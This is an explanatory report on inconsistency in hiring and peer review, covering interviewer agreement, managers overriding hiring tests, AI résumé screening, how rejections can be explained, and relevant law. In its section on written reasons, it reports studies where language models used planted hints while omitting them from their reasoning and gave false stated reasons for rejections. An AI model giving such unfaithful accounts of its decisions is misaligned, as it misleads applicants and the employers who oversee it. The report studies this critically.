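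Peer review provides a measurement on a large scale. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 scores that 1,474 reviewers gave to papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They split each score, on a ten-point scale, into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's strictness + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

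The variance of these parts, which measures how much each one spreads the scores, was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for strictness and 1.27 for personal opinion. Strictness therefore explains only about 9% of the variation, and shared quality and personal opinion explain almost equal shares of the rest. Conference organisers have corrected for strictness for years, but this removes only the smallest of the three parts.

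The model has no separate term for day-to-day variation, so the 1.27 includes it along with real differences of opinion. The shared part may not be true quality, because if every reviewer is impressed by long reference lists, that preference counts as shared quality.

### How far interviewers agree

Researchers usually express agreement between interviewers as a number from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The standard comparison of interview types is a 1995 meta-analysis by Conway and colleagues, which pooled 111 measurements. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) reports that the average agreement in that analysis was 0.59 for highly structured one-to-one interviews and 0.37 for unstructured interviews. In highly structured interviews, interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale.

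If ratings follow a bell curve, an agreement of 0.37 means that when one interviewer rates a candidate above average, another does too about 62% of the time. At 0.59 the figure is 70%, and by chance it would be 50%. Judge and colleagues think agreement in the typical interview is close to 0.37, because most employers don't use structured interviews.

*Employment Interview Reliability*, a newer meta-analysis by Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2013), covers 125 measurements and 32,428 people. Agreement between interviewers was 0.74 when they sat on the same panel, but only 0.44 when they met the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, whereas separate interviewers may ask different questions, and the candidate may be tired on one of the days. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to what would happen if a different manager got the shortlist.

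Huffcutt and colleagues also found less agreement than they expected between separate interviewers in highly structured interviews, which casts some doubt on the 0.59. The overall average of 0.70 from the 1995 meta-analysis is too optimistic for most employers because it includes panel interviews, although Brauer and Sendatzki (2024) consider it satisfactory in *The Interview as an Assessment Method in Psychology*.

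These figures are old, and newer ones are scarce. Morales and López (2026) note in *The Interview Trap* that most meta-analyses since 2015 have dealt with validity (how well interviews predict performance), and that agreement has received less attention.

Interviewers disagree partly because they remember different things. Judge and colleagues describe a 1971 study that gave managers a 20-question factual test after a 20-minute videotaped interview. Some answered all 20 correctly, but the average manager got 10. Two managers who each remember only half of an interview can easily judge it differently.

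### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) tested whether managers who go against a hiring test know something the test misses. The study covered 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and responses to job scenarios, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked.

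The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare nearly 266,000 people hired with or without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Length of stay matters in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training.

To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted every case in which a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over an available green or yellow one. They divided this count by the most cases possible with the same applicants and number of hires. Suppose a manager has 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants and hires 3 greens and 2 yellows. Each yellow was hired over 7 rejected greens, which makes 14 cases. Hiring the 5 reds instead would have made 75 cases, so the override rate is 14/75, or 19%. The average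 rate in the data was 22%.

If managers overruled the test only when they had useful private knowledge, those who did so more often should have made better hires. They made worse ones. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an override rate one standard deviation higher went with hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers rarely overrule the test would keep its workers about 15% longer than a firm whose managers often do. (The comparison is between the 10th and 90th percentiles of managers.)

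The data don't include job offers, so some managers may have hired yellow applicants only after the green ones turned them down. But the pattern held in applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also had output per hour for 62,427 workers, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

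Managers chose how often to override, so the frequent overriders may differ from the others in ways the data don't show. The result also concerns simple, solitary work, and the managers were HR staff who generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager choosing someone for her own team has more chance to learn from her mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence from skilled jobs that points the other way, including Hoffman's later study with Tadelis, in which employees' subjective ratings of their managers matched objective measures of performance.

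Hoffman has since put the conclusion more mildly. In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview with the economic consultancy Analysis Group, he says that the pattern varied across managers and that firms should guide managers' judgement instead of removing it. This fits the data, which show that overrides did harm on average but don't show which individual overrides were mistakes.

### When inconsistent recruiters make a better algorithm

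Cowgill studied a more skilled job, software engineering. A large company trained an algorithm on its hiring records to predict who would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overrode experienced résumé screeners at random, and the interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been chosen. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired.

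The gains came from non-traditional candidates, such as people from non-elite colleges or without a referral. Because recruiters were inconsistent, there were records of how such candidates had done, and Cowgill's model shows how much inconsistency is needed for this.

In an example with invented numbers, non-traditional candidates pass 60% of their interviews and traditional candidates pass 30%. Recruiters prefer traditional candidates but, because of mood or chance, interview the non-traditional one in 20% of cases. The records include only who got an offer, so a candidate without an interview counts as a failure. The algorithm therefore learns a success rate of 0.20 × 60% = 12% for non-traditional candidates and 0.80 × 30% = 24% for traditional ones, and it always picks the traditional candidate.

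| How often recruiters choose the non-traditional candidate | Learned rate, non-traditional | Learned rate, traditional | The algorithm always picks | Pass rate with recruiters | Pass rate with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | Traditional | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | Traditional | 36% | 30% |
| 40% | 24% | 18% | Non-traditional | 42% | 60% |

If recruiters are perfectly consistent, the algorithm copies their bias and changes nothing. If they are slightly inconsistent, it makes hiring worse, because it stops them from occasionally choosing the non-traditional candidates who were helping the firm. It improves on the recruiters only when they choose the non-traditional candidate more than a third of the time. This threshold depends on how much more often non-traditional candidates pass. If they passed 90% of the time and traditional candidates 10%, the threshold would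 be only 10%.

The model assumes that recruiters' moods are unrelated to how good a candidate is. It also implies that a close match to past decisions is a bad sign in a screening algorithm, because the match is closest when recruiters were consistent and the algorithm has learned their bias.

### Two committees, the same papers

Research conferences, like idea contests, have many submissions, few places and no agreed measure of quality. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 organisers, ran the first test. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* It took place in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers. The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment.

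| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on accepting | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

How serious the disagreement looks depends on the measure. The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, but most papers are rejected, and agreeing to reject is easy. One committee would have rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreed rejections. Without them, disagreement rises from 23% to 27%.

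Some of the disagreement concerned close calls. Committee chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if those cases count as agreement, disagreement falls from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Evaluators disagree more about the winners as a contest gets more selective. In 2021 the committees also nominated the best papers, about 3%, for talks and short presentations. One committee nominated 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common, compared with about 1 expected by chance. These nominations also depended on which papers would interest a wide audience, which is a matter of taste. If the conference had accepted a third of papers, the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject would have fallen from 51% to 43%. An idea contest with one winner is more selective than either the nominations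 or the acceptance decisions.

In the Hyve contests, Hyve's experts screened the consumer goods company's ideas again and kept 38% of them, but only one of the five funded ones. Picking 38% at random would have kept about two of the five on average, and one or none more than a third of the time. So the two groups of experts showed no sign of agreeing about the best ideas, but five ideas are too few to prove that they disagreed.

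Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS authors and found that even co-authors, who know their papers best, disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better. Authors also overestimated their chance of acceptance, with a median estimate of about 70% when the real rate was about 25%.

### Why nobody can settle a disagreement about ideas

The firms in *Discretion in Hiring* could find out within months whether a hire had stayed. Ideas take much longer to show results, and most organisations develop only the ideas they select, so the judges never find out whether they were wrong to reject the others. When a selected idea fails, the cause may be a small budget or a poor launch.

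Research papers are unusual because authors often publish the rejected ones elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence used this to check the 2014 reviewers' judgments seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not good ones.

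Like the Hyve results, this supports using a screen to remove the weakest entries. It gives no reason to think that a jury's ranking of the remaining entries means much, at least when the jury has only the text to go on.

Citations are a rough measure, though. They depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are, and they miss a paper's effect on industry or policy. The accepted papers also had a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation with citations. Even with seven years of public citation records, it is still unclear whether the reviewers misjudged the accepted papers or citations are a poor measure of their quality, and a firm that funds five ideas a year has far less evidence for judging its reviewers.

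### The case for letting judges differ

People may know things that are hard to put into data. Choudhary and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager whose life experience helps her judge whether someone will fit the team. An algorithm can use the candidate's education and skills, but not what the manager has learned from twenty years of seeing which teams worked. If that knowledge matters more than the résumé, she can judge the candidate better than an algorithm that processes the résumé perfectly.

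Grant reviewers can recognise quality that metrics miss, but they can also be biased. A 2015 study by Li and Agha, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, found that reviewers' judgements contain information about the quality of scientific proposals that CVs and other metrics don't. In a 2017 study of grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health, Danielle Li found that evaluators judged work close to their own more precisely, but that such work was also 2.2% more likely to win funding. Barring evaluators from judging work in their own fields would therefore remove expertise as well as favouritism.

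Disagreement also spreads risk. Cortes and Lawrence argue that since some decisions will be wrong anyway, variation can stop a committee from making the same error about the same type of paper every time. Suppose an excellent but unusual applicant applies to five firms, and each manager has a 60% chance of rejecting her. If the managers judge independently, all five reject her only 8% of the time. If the firms all use the same screen, and it has a 60% chance of rejecting her, all five reject her 60% of the time.

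This benefits the applicant and society more than any one employer, which still hires worse people on average if its managers' decisions are noisy. Noisy decisions also give an algorithm something to learn from, but Cowgill points out that they do so inefficiently. A firm that wants to learn about unusual candidates learns more by deliberately choosing some of them for interviews, as the exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* does, than by waiting for a recruiter to pick them by chance.

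### How to tell judgement from noise

An employer can test whether disagreement reflects useful knowledge, because knowledge and noise predict different results.

| Test | Result if people know something useful | Result if they don't | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one person the same case twice | Similar ratings | Different ratings | No result in the studies above |
| Compare managers who overrule a test often and rarely | Frequent overriders hire better people | They hire people who are no better or worse | Worse, in Hoffman and colleagues' data |
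| Predict outcomes from the human score and the algorithm's score together | Both scores help | Only the algorithm's score helps | Nearly all the weight goes to the algorithm, in Cowgill's data |
| Compare strict and generous recruiters who get random applicants | Strict recruiters' picks do better at interview | Their picks do equally well | Equally well, in *Hiring as Exploration* |

All three findings are unfavourable to the human judges, but two come from people reading résumés, where the algorithm has nearly all the information they have. Choudhary and colleagues' argument applies to judgements that use other information, such as an interview or experience of the team. None of the three comes from managers who had interviewed candidates for their own teams in skilled jobs, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of judgement the two-stage design relies on.

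Testing individual managers is harder. Judge and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Pulakos and others of 62 interviewers who each did about 25 structured interviews. For each interviewer, the researchers correlated the ratings with the later performance of the people hired, and the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.65. Judge and colleagues conclude that interviewers differ vastly in skill. But with 25 cases, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 by chance. If all 62 interviewers had been equally skilled, with a true correlation of 0.28, their results would still have ranged from roughly −0.15 to 0.7.

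An employer would need about 85 hires with known outcomes to measure one manager's accuracy to within 0.2 either way, and few managers ever make that many. Employers could more realistically pool data from many managers and test whether overrides in general, or overrides for a stated reason such as "worked with her before", lead to better hires. This requires managers to write down their reasons when they override.

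### What structure and extra judges add

Structured interviews improve accuracy as well as agreement. In a 1994 meta-analysis that Judge and colleagues report, structured interviews correlated at 0.31 with later job performance and unstructured ones at 0.23. The other way to cut noise is to average several people's ratings, and a standard formula gives the agreement to expect:

agreement of the average = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

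Here m is the number of interviewers and r is the agreement between two of them. In the table, the rows for one interviewer are measured averages from the meta-analyses, and the rows for three are calculations that assume independent errors.

| | Agreement | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|
| One unstructured interviewer | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Average of three unstructured interviewers | 0.64 | 0.30 |
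| One structured interviewer | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Average of three structured interviewers | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Structuring the interview achieves about as much as tripling the number of interviewers, and takes much less of the managers' time. Doing both helps further, but accuracy rises much less than agreement. We would expect this if interviewers share some errors, because averaging can't remove those. *Structured interviews*, by Huffcutt and Murphy, describes a tax accountant who excels technically but seems distant, and loses to a livelier candidate who knows less. Three interviewers asking identical questions may all make that mistake.

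Huffcutt and Murphy also warn that "structured" can refer to any of 18 elements, of which a typical study uses about six. A more recent analysis puts the average accuracy of structured interviews at 0.42, the highest of any selection method it covers, though its statistical corrections raise the figures. That accuracy varies by 0.24 in either direction, the widest variation among the leading methods, so an employer can't count on the average just by buying a list of questions.

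The formula also assumes that judges differ independently, and the NeurIPS results suggest that it overestimates agreement between committees. With Cortes and Lawrence's estimates, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Their simulation also predicted that 63% of accepted papers would be accepted again, but only about half were. They found that chance could explain this gap in a sample of 166 papers, but the 2021 experiment also found about half with five times as many. One possible reason is that the same chair chooses all of a paper's reviewers, who may then have similar views. Three interviewers from one department could also have similar views.

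Discussion does little to increase agreement. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the reviewers discussed the papers and 0.586 afterwards. The 1995 meta-analysis of interviews found that using several ratings raised agreement when employers combined them by a formula, but not when they combined them by judgement. So an employer that wants the benefit of three interviewers should collect their scores separately and average them before the meeting.

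### Averaging a person with an AI score

An AI can serve as one of the judges. Choudhary and colleagues call this an ensemble, and argue that it can help even if the AI is less accurate than the person, as long as the two make different mistakes. If the manager overrates a candidate and the AI underrates her, their errors partly cancel when the scores are averaged. The usual two-stage design gives the AI and the manager different tasks, so their errors cannot cancel this way.

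How different the mistakes need to be follows from a simple formula. If the person's scores correlate with later performance at a, the AI's at b, and the two sets of scores correlate with each other at c, then

accuracy of the average = (a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

Suppose a manager's structured interview has an accuracy of 0.31 and the AI has an accuracy of 0.25. If their scores correlate at only 0.2, the average has an accuracy of 0.36, the same as three structured interviewers. If they correlate at 0.8 because both judge much the same things, the average has an accuracy of 0.30, slightly worse than the manager alone. If they correlate at 0.2 but the AI's accuracy is only 0.10, the average falls to 0.26.

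Averaging two judges' scores generally beats using the better judge alone only if the weaker one is accurate enough. When the scores correlate at 0.2, the weaker judge must be at least 55% as accurate as the stronger. The threshold is 69% at a correlation of 0.43, which is Parasurama and Ipeirotis's estimate for screening and managers' decisions, and 90% at 0.8. Cowgill's résumé screeners evidently fell short, since the best combination gave them almost no weight. An employer with outcome data can estimate the weights in the same way instead of weighting the judges equally.

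Averaging each manager's score with an AI score also raises agreement between managers, but higher agreement doesn't prove that the decisions are better. Suppose two managers' scores from unstructured interviews correlate at 0.37 with each other and at 0.2 with an AI score. If each manager averages their score with the AI score, the averaged scores correlate at 0.74. If both managers used the same list of random numbers instead of the AI scores, the correlation would still be 0.69. An employer that reports a large rise in consistency after adding AI scores should also be able to show that its hires got better.

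If the screen shortlists the top 30 of 600, all 30 have high AI scores, and the differences between those scores may be too small to add much. Averaging in a different AI score, such as one from a skills test that the screen didn't use, would help more.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that ensembles have a practical advantage because the person and the AI each judge every case, so the firm can see how well either would have done alone and go back if the combination isn't working. In hiring, the firm can make this comparison only among the people it hires. Choudhary and colleagues are also proposing how firms should decide, since they couldn't yet point to widespread use of ensembles, and they deliberately leave out generative AI, which many résumé screens now use.

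## Who can explain the outcome

The manager can tell the 29 other people on the shortlist why the winner beat them. The 570 applicants the AI screened out would have to ask whoever set the cut-off or built the screen, who may not know either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes a supply chain in which a vendor builds its hiring software on another company's language model, often without the technical information needed to show how the whole product works. The employer using that software knows even less.

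The type of cut-off also affects how an employer can explain a rejection. With a minimum score, the applicant's own file is enough. If only the top 30 go through, the person in 31st place was rejected because 30 others scored higher, so a full explanation would have to account for their scores as well.

### Reasons written after seeing a score

Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed that people tend to follow an AI screen's recommendations. The manager may therefore have picked the winner because the AI ranked her first, and thought of his reason afterwards.

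*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two flaws in language models' explanations that managers' explanations can also have. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Suppose the manager says he chose the winner because she had already moved a company to a new payroll system. His explanation is incomplete if her rank also swayed him, and unsound if he noticed the payroll project only after deciding.

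An outsider can at least check the manager's reason against the shortlist. If six of the other 29 candidates have also moved a company to a new system, that experience doesn't explain why he chose her over those six. If the AI ranked her first and the six between 8th and 25th, the ranking is the most obvious possible explanation. A reason that applies only to her would explain the choice better, but a manager who wants such a reason can usually find some detail that nobody else shares.

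The best evidence of why the human decision-maker chose a candidate is the choice and reason they wrote down before seeing any scores. Even then, the reason explains only why they chose that candidate over the others on the shortlist.

### Scoring rules that people can read

If a screen's scoring rule is short enough, the simplest way to explain the screen is to publish the rule. Suppose the screen gives 30 points for a payroll certificate, 4 points for each year of experience up to ten, and 15 points for having moved a company to a new system, and passes everyone with at least 60. An applicant with the certificate and six years of experience scores 54. She knows why she failed and that she would have passed with two more years. If the software misread her dates and counted one year instead of six, she can see that too.

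According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, screens that count weighted keywords are comparatively transparent but bad at capturing meaning. The paper reports that most researchers have moved on to methods that turn text into long lists of numbers, which nobody can read the way they can read weighted keywords.

A rule can be easy to read and still give a poor reason for rejecting an idea. The organisers of a Hyve contest could tell an author that the model rejected her idea because of its unusual vocabulary, and she could fairly ask what that had to do with the idea's quality.

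An employer could also have a language model check each qualification and then add up the results with a fixed rule. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how well models do this checking. For each of 14 jobs in India, they had GPT-5.6 write a résumé that met the required qualifications and no more. They then made variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times.

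All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but not removed ones. MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. A screen built on MiniMax-M3 could therefore give an applicant a clear calculation with wrong entries. She can check the entries in her own file, but not whether the screen credited a rival with a qualification he lacks.

### Feature attributions

If the rule is too complicated to read, software can estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The best-known method, Shapley values, starts with a baseline applicant, replaces their characteristics one by one with the real applicant's, and records how much each replacement changes the score. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each characteristic.

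These figures are easy to misread. Suppose a screen gives a score of 80 to anyone who has both a certificate and five years of experience, and 40 to everyone else. An applicant with neither scores 40 points below a baseline applicant who has both, and the method attributes 20 of those points to each missing qualification. She may conclude that a certificate would raise her score by 20 points, but her score would stay at 40 unless she also had the experience.

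An attribution also depends on the baseline, and different methods can disagree about the same model. Attributions are more useful to the employer than to the applicant. If a gap in employment accounts for a large part of many rejections, the employer should look into it, even if the exact share is uncertain.

### A language model's written reasons

A language model can also write reasons for every rejection, but those reasons may not be what produced the score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* has an example in which a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and gives her 74% and him 26%. If her age or sex contributed to that result but the written reasons mentioned only her problem-solving skills, the employer could not tell from the text.

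*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers planted hints in a question. The models used the hints to reach their answers but left them out of their written reasoning. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also seldom mentioned the hints.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested the kind of reasons a rejected applicant would get. The models answered quiz questions by choosing among several people or films, each with a short profile, and then said which option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact the model called missing.

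When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. One model had ruled out a 1921 film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving the date of death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so the stated reason seems to have been a real one in this case.

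The results were mixed over many cases. With three models and four options per question, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a plausible range of 1.5 to 8.3. Rastogi could not confirm the effect with three other models, or with the original three when the questions had six options. The strongest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to an option the model had not mentioned. So a model that seems to respond to its own reason may partly be responding to any extra text about the runner-up.

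In a pilot with 40 questions, models named a specific rejected option and its defect 21% of the time without prompting and 72.5% when asked, but their accuracy was the same either way. These were small models answering trivia questions. Larger models reading résumés may do better, but an employer who relies on their written reasons has to show that they do.

Roy and colleagues found a related problem with résumés. The new justification was flawed in all 93 cases where an improper instruction reversed a model's decision, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held.

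### Rerunning the screen with one change

The employer can also test the screen directly by changing one fact in a résumé the screen rejected and screening it again. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generalized this test in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They make changes whose correct effect on the verdict they know, then check whether the screen's verdict matches. Roy and colleagues built their résumés the same way.

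One rerun isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If a résumé passes 2 of 20 runs as submitted and 15 of 20 with a payroll certificate added, the certificate clearly matters to this screen. If the counts were 9 and 12, the difference could be chance.

Whether an employer can explain an outcome also depends on what it asks the model for. For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones added. Yet when Roy and colleagues asked the same model for a pass or fail verdict, it shortlisted every version every time. An employer with only these verdicts would have concluded that the missing qualifications made no difference. An employer who wants to explain rejections should therefore ask for scores and keep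 them.

Reruns can also uncover rules that nobody chose. The job descriptions listed certain qualifications as required, without weighting them. But in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, the effect on the score depended on which required qualification was missing. The models were in effect weighting the qualifications differently, and no one at a company using them could have said what the weights were.

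Results for one person can differ from the average. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames linked to India's disadvantaged castes and tribes. But when the same IT résumé was missing two qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Both versions had scored 85 when complete. Nadar is one of the surnames linked to the disadvantaged groups. Some other differences favored those surnames.

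Rerunning the AI screen with a changed résumé tests the real system, so it gives better evidence than a written rationale. But it shows only the effects of the changes someone thought to try. A résumé with 20 facts allows 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes, and sometimes only a pair would alter the result. A rerun also can't show whether a fact should affect the result.

### A record of both stages

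An outsider can check these explanations only if the employer has kept the necessary records. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* argues that an employer should be able to reconstruct what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed, and where human judgement was used. The record should also show whether a score served as a cut-off, a ranking or one input among several. The table applies this to the 600 applications.

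| Part of the decision | What to keep | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Each résumé as sent, and as the software parsed it | Whether the screen scored the right facts |
| Screen | Model version, prompt, criteria, cut-off, and all 600 scores | Whether the same rule applied to everyone |
| Exceptions | Who waived a requirement, for whom and why | Whether an applicant met the requirement or someone excused her from it |
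| Shortlist | What the manager saw, in what order, and which files he opened | Whether he had a real chance to disagree |
| Final choice | His scores, reasons and overrides, with the times | Whether he wrote his reasons before he saw the AI's scores |
| Rejected applications | People's verdicts on a sample of the 570 | Roughly how many good applicants the screen removed |

The row on exceptions follows Roy and colleagues, who point out that waiving a qualification and finding that the applicant has it lead to the same outcome. If the record doesn't distinguish the two, a reviewer can't tell whether the applicant got through on merit, by permission or by mistake. Roy and colleagues add that nobody has yet tested whether records that make this distinction help reviewers catch errors.

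For the 570 rejected applicants, the sample of rejected applications is the most important part of the record, because the rest shows only that the screen followed its rule. Suppose the company draws 60 of the 570 at random, mixes them with the 30 shortlisted applications, and gives all 90 to a recruiter who doesn't know which are which. At two minutes each, the review takes three hours. If the recruiter would have shortlisted 3 of the 60, the best estimate is that the screen removed about 28 applicants whom a person would have passed, though the plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 79. A company that repeats this for each vacancy will soon have a much better estimate.

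The recruiter's verdicts on the 30 shortlisted applications show how strict she is. If she would pass only half of them, her verdicts on the applications the screen rejected also reflect her own standards, not just the screen's mistakes.

The employer should store the outputs as well as the settings, because the supplier may withdraw that version of the language model, and then nobody can rerun the screen. But the records also contain personal data about rejected applicants. Zhao and Wei note that China's data protection law generally requires the shortest retention period that the purpose allows, while a separate rule requires recruitment platforms to keep recruitment information for at least three years.

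### What the law makes of the human final choice

Zhao and Wei checked the status of the EU and New York rules in September 2026. The table summarises them and adds US discrimination law, the subject of *Mobley v. Workday*.

| Law | Main duty | Does a human final choice change it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing | It can for the 30, but not for the 570 |
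| EU AI Act | Documentation, logs, human oversight and explanations | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audit, published summary and notice to candidates | Sometimes, depending on the weight of the score |
| US discrimination law | No unjustified practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group | Probably not for the screening step; courts are still deciding how far vendors are liable |

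Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The screen's 570 rejections are still automated, even though a manager later chooses among the 30.

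The shortlisted 30 are a harder case because of the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. One of its reasons was that the applicant would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

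Applied to hiring, the ruling would mean that a vendor's score can count as a decision even if a manager signs off on the result. This is an inference, because the ruling was about credit, but the two situations are very similar. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court said that handing over a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but that telling the person how different data would have changed the result could be. Rerunning the screen with one input changed produces that kind of explanation.

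The EU AI Act classifies systems by their intended use, and its high-risk list includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", whoever makes the final choice. Providers must keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible, and employers must assign competent people to oversee the systems. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an employer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so this right can cover the 30 applicants a human reviews as well as the 570 the AI screens out.

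The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. Scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling, so a résumé screen is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. Under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, a provider that uses the exemption must still document its assessment and register the system.

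The same regulation postponed the main duties for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating this as a general pause. GDPR duties already apply. The right to an explanation probably has little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

The human role matters most under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers tools whose scores or recommendations substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a conclusion from other evidence. If the manager treats the score as a minor factor among the 30, the law may not apply to that stage. But the law counts screening as an employment decision, and the score was the only factor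 for the 570. An audit under this law compares groups, so an applicant can't learn from it why she was rejected.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a screening software vendor can avoid liability because its customers make the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's software. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that nobody had read his application. A timestamped decision record would show whether anyone had read it before the rejection.

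In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be an agent of the employers, though she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of another motion to dismiss. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that key claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law survived, including the argument that employment gaps can serve as a proxy for disability. Workday had objected that many of the applicants and jobs were outside California. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the judge accepted for now that the alleged scoring and rejections originated there.

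These rulings determine which claims can go forward, not whether the software discriminated or who would be liable if it did. The older law is clearer for employers. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), candidates had to pass a test to be considered for promotion. The test disproportionately excluded Black candidates, although the final promotions did not. The US Supreme Court held that the fair overall result was no defence against claims by the people the test had excluded. Showing that a manager chose fairly among 30 applicants would therefore be a weak defence against a claim about the 570 the software screened out.

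The hiring rules in the AI Act and New York's law do not cover idea contests, so an organiser who uses the same two stages can reject entries without giving entrants these explanations, unless the contest's terms promise them.

### How applicants react to human review

Zhou, Li and Cao (2026) ran two studies for *Rejected applicant reactions to artificial intelligence/human manager-based recruitment*. According to Zhao and Wei, applicants reacted better when a person reviewed the AI's rejection.

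Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much such a review matters compared with other features of a hiring system. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The features varied at random, so they could estimate how much each one raised a system's chance of being chosen.

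| Feature | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
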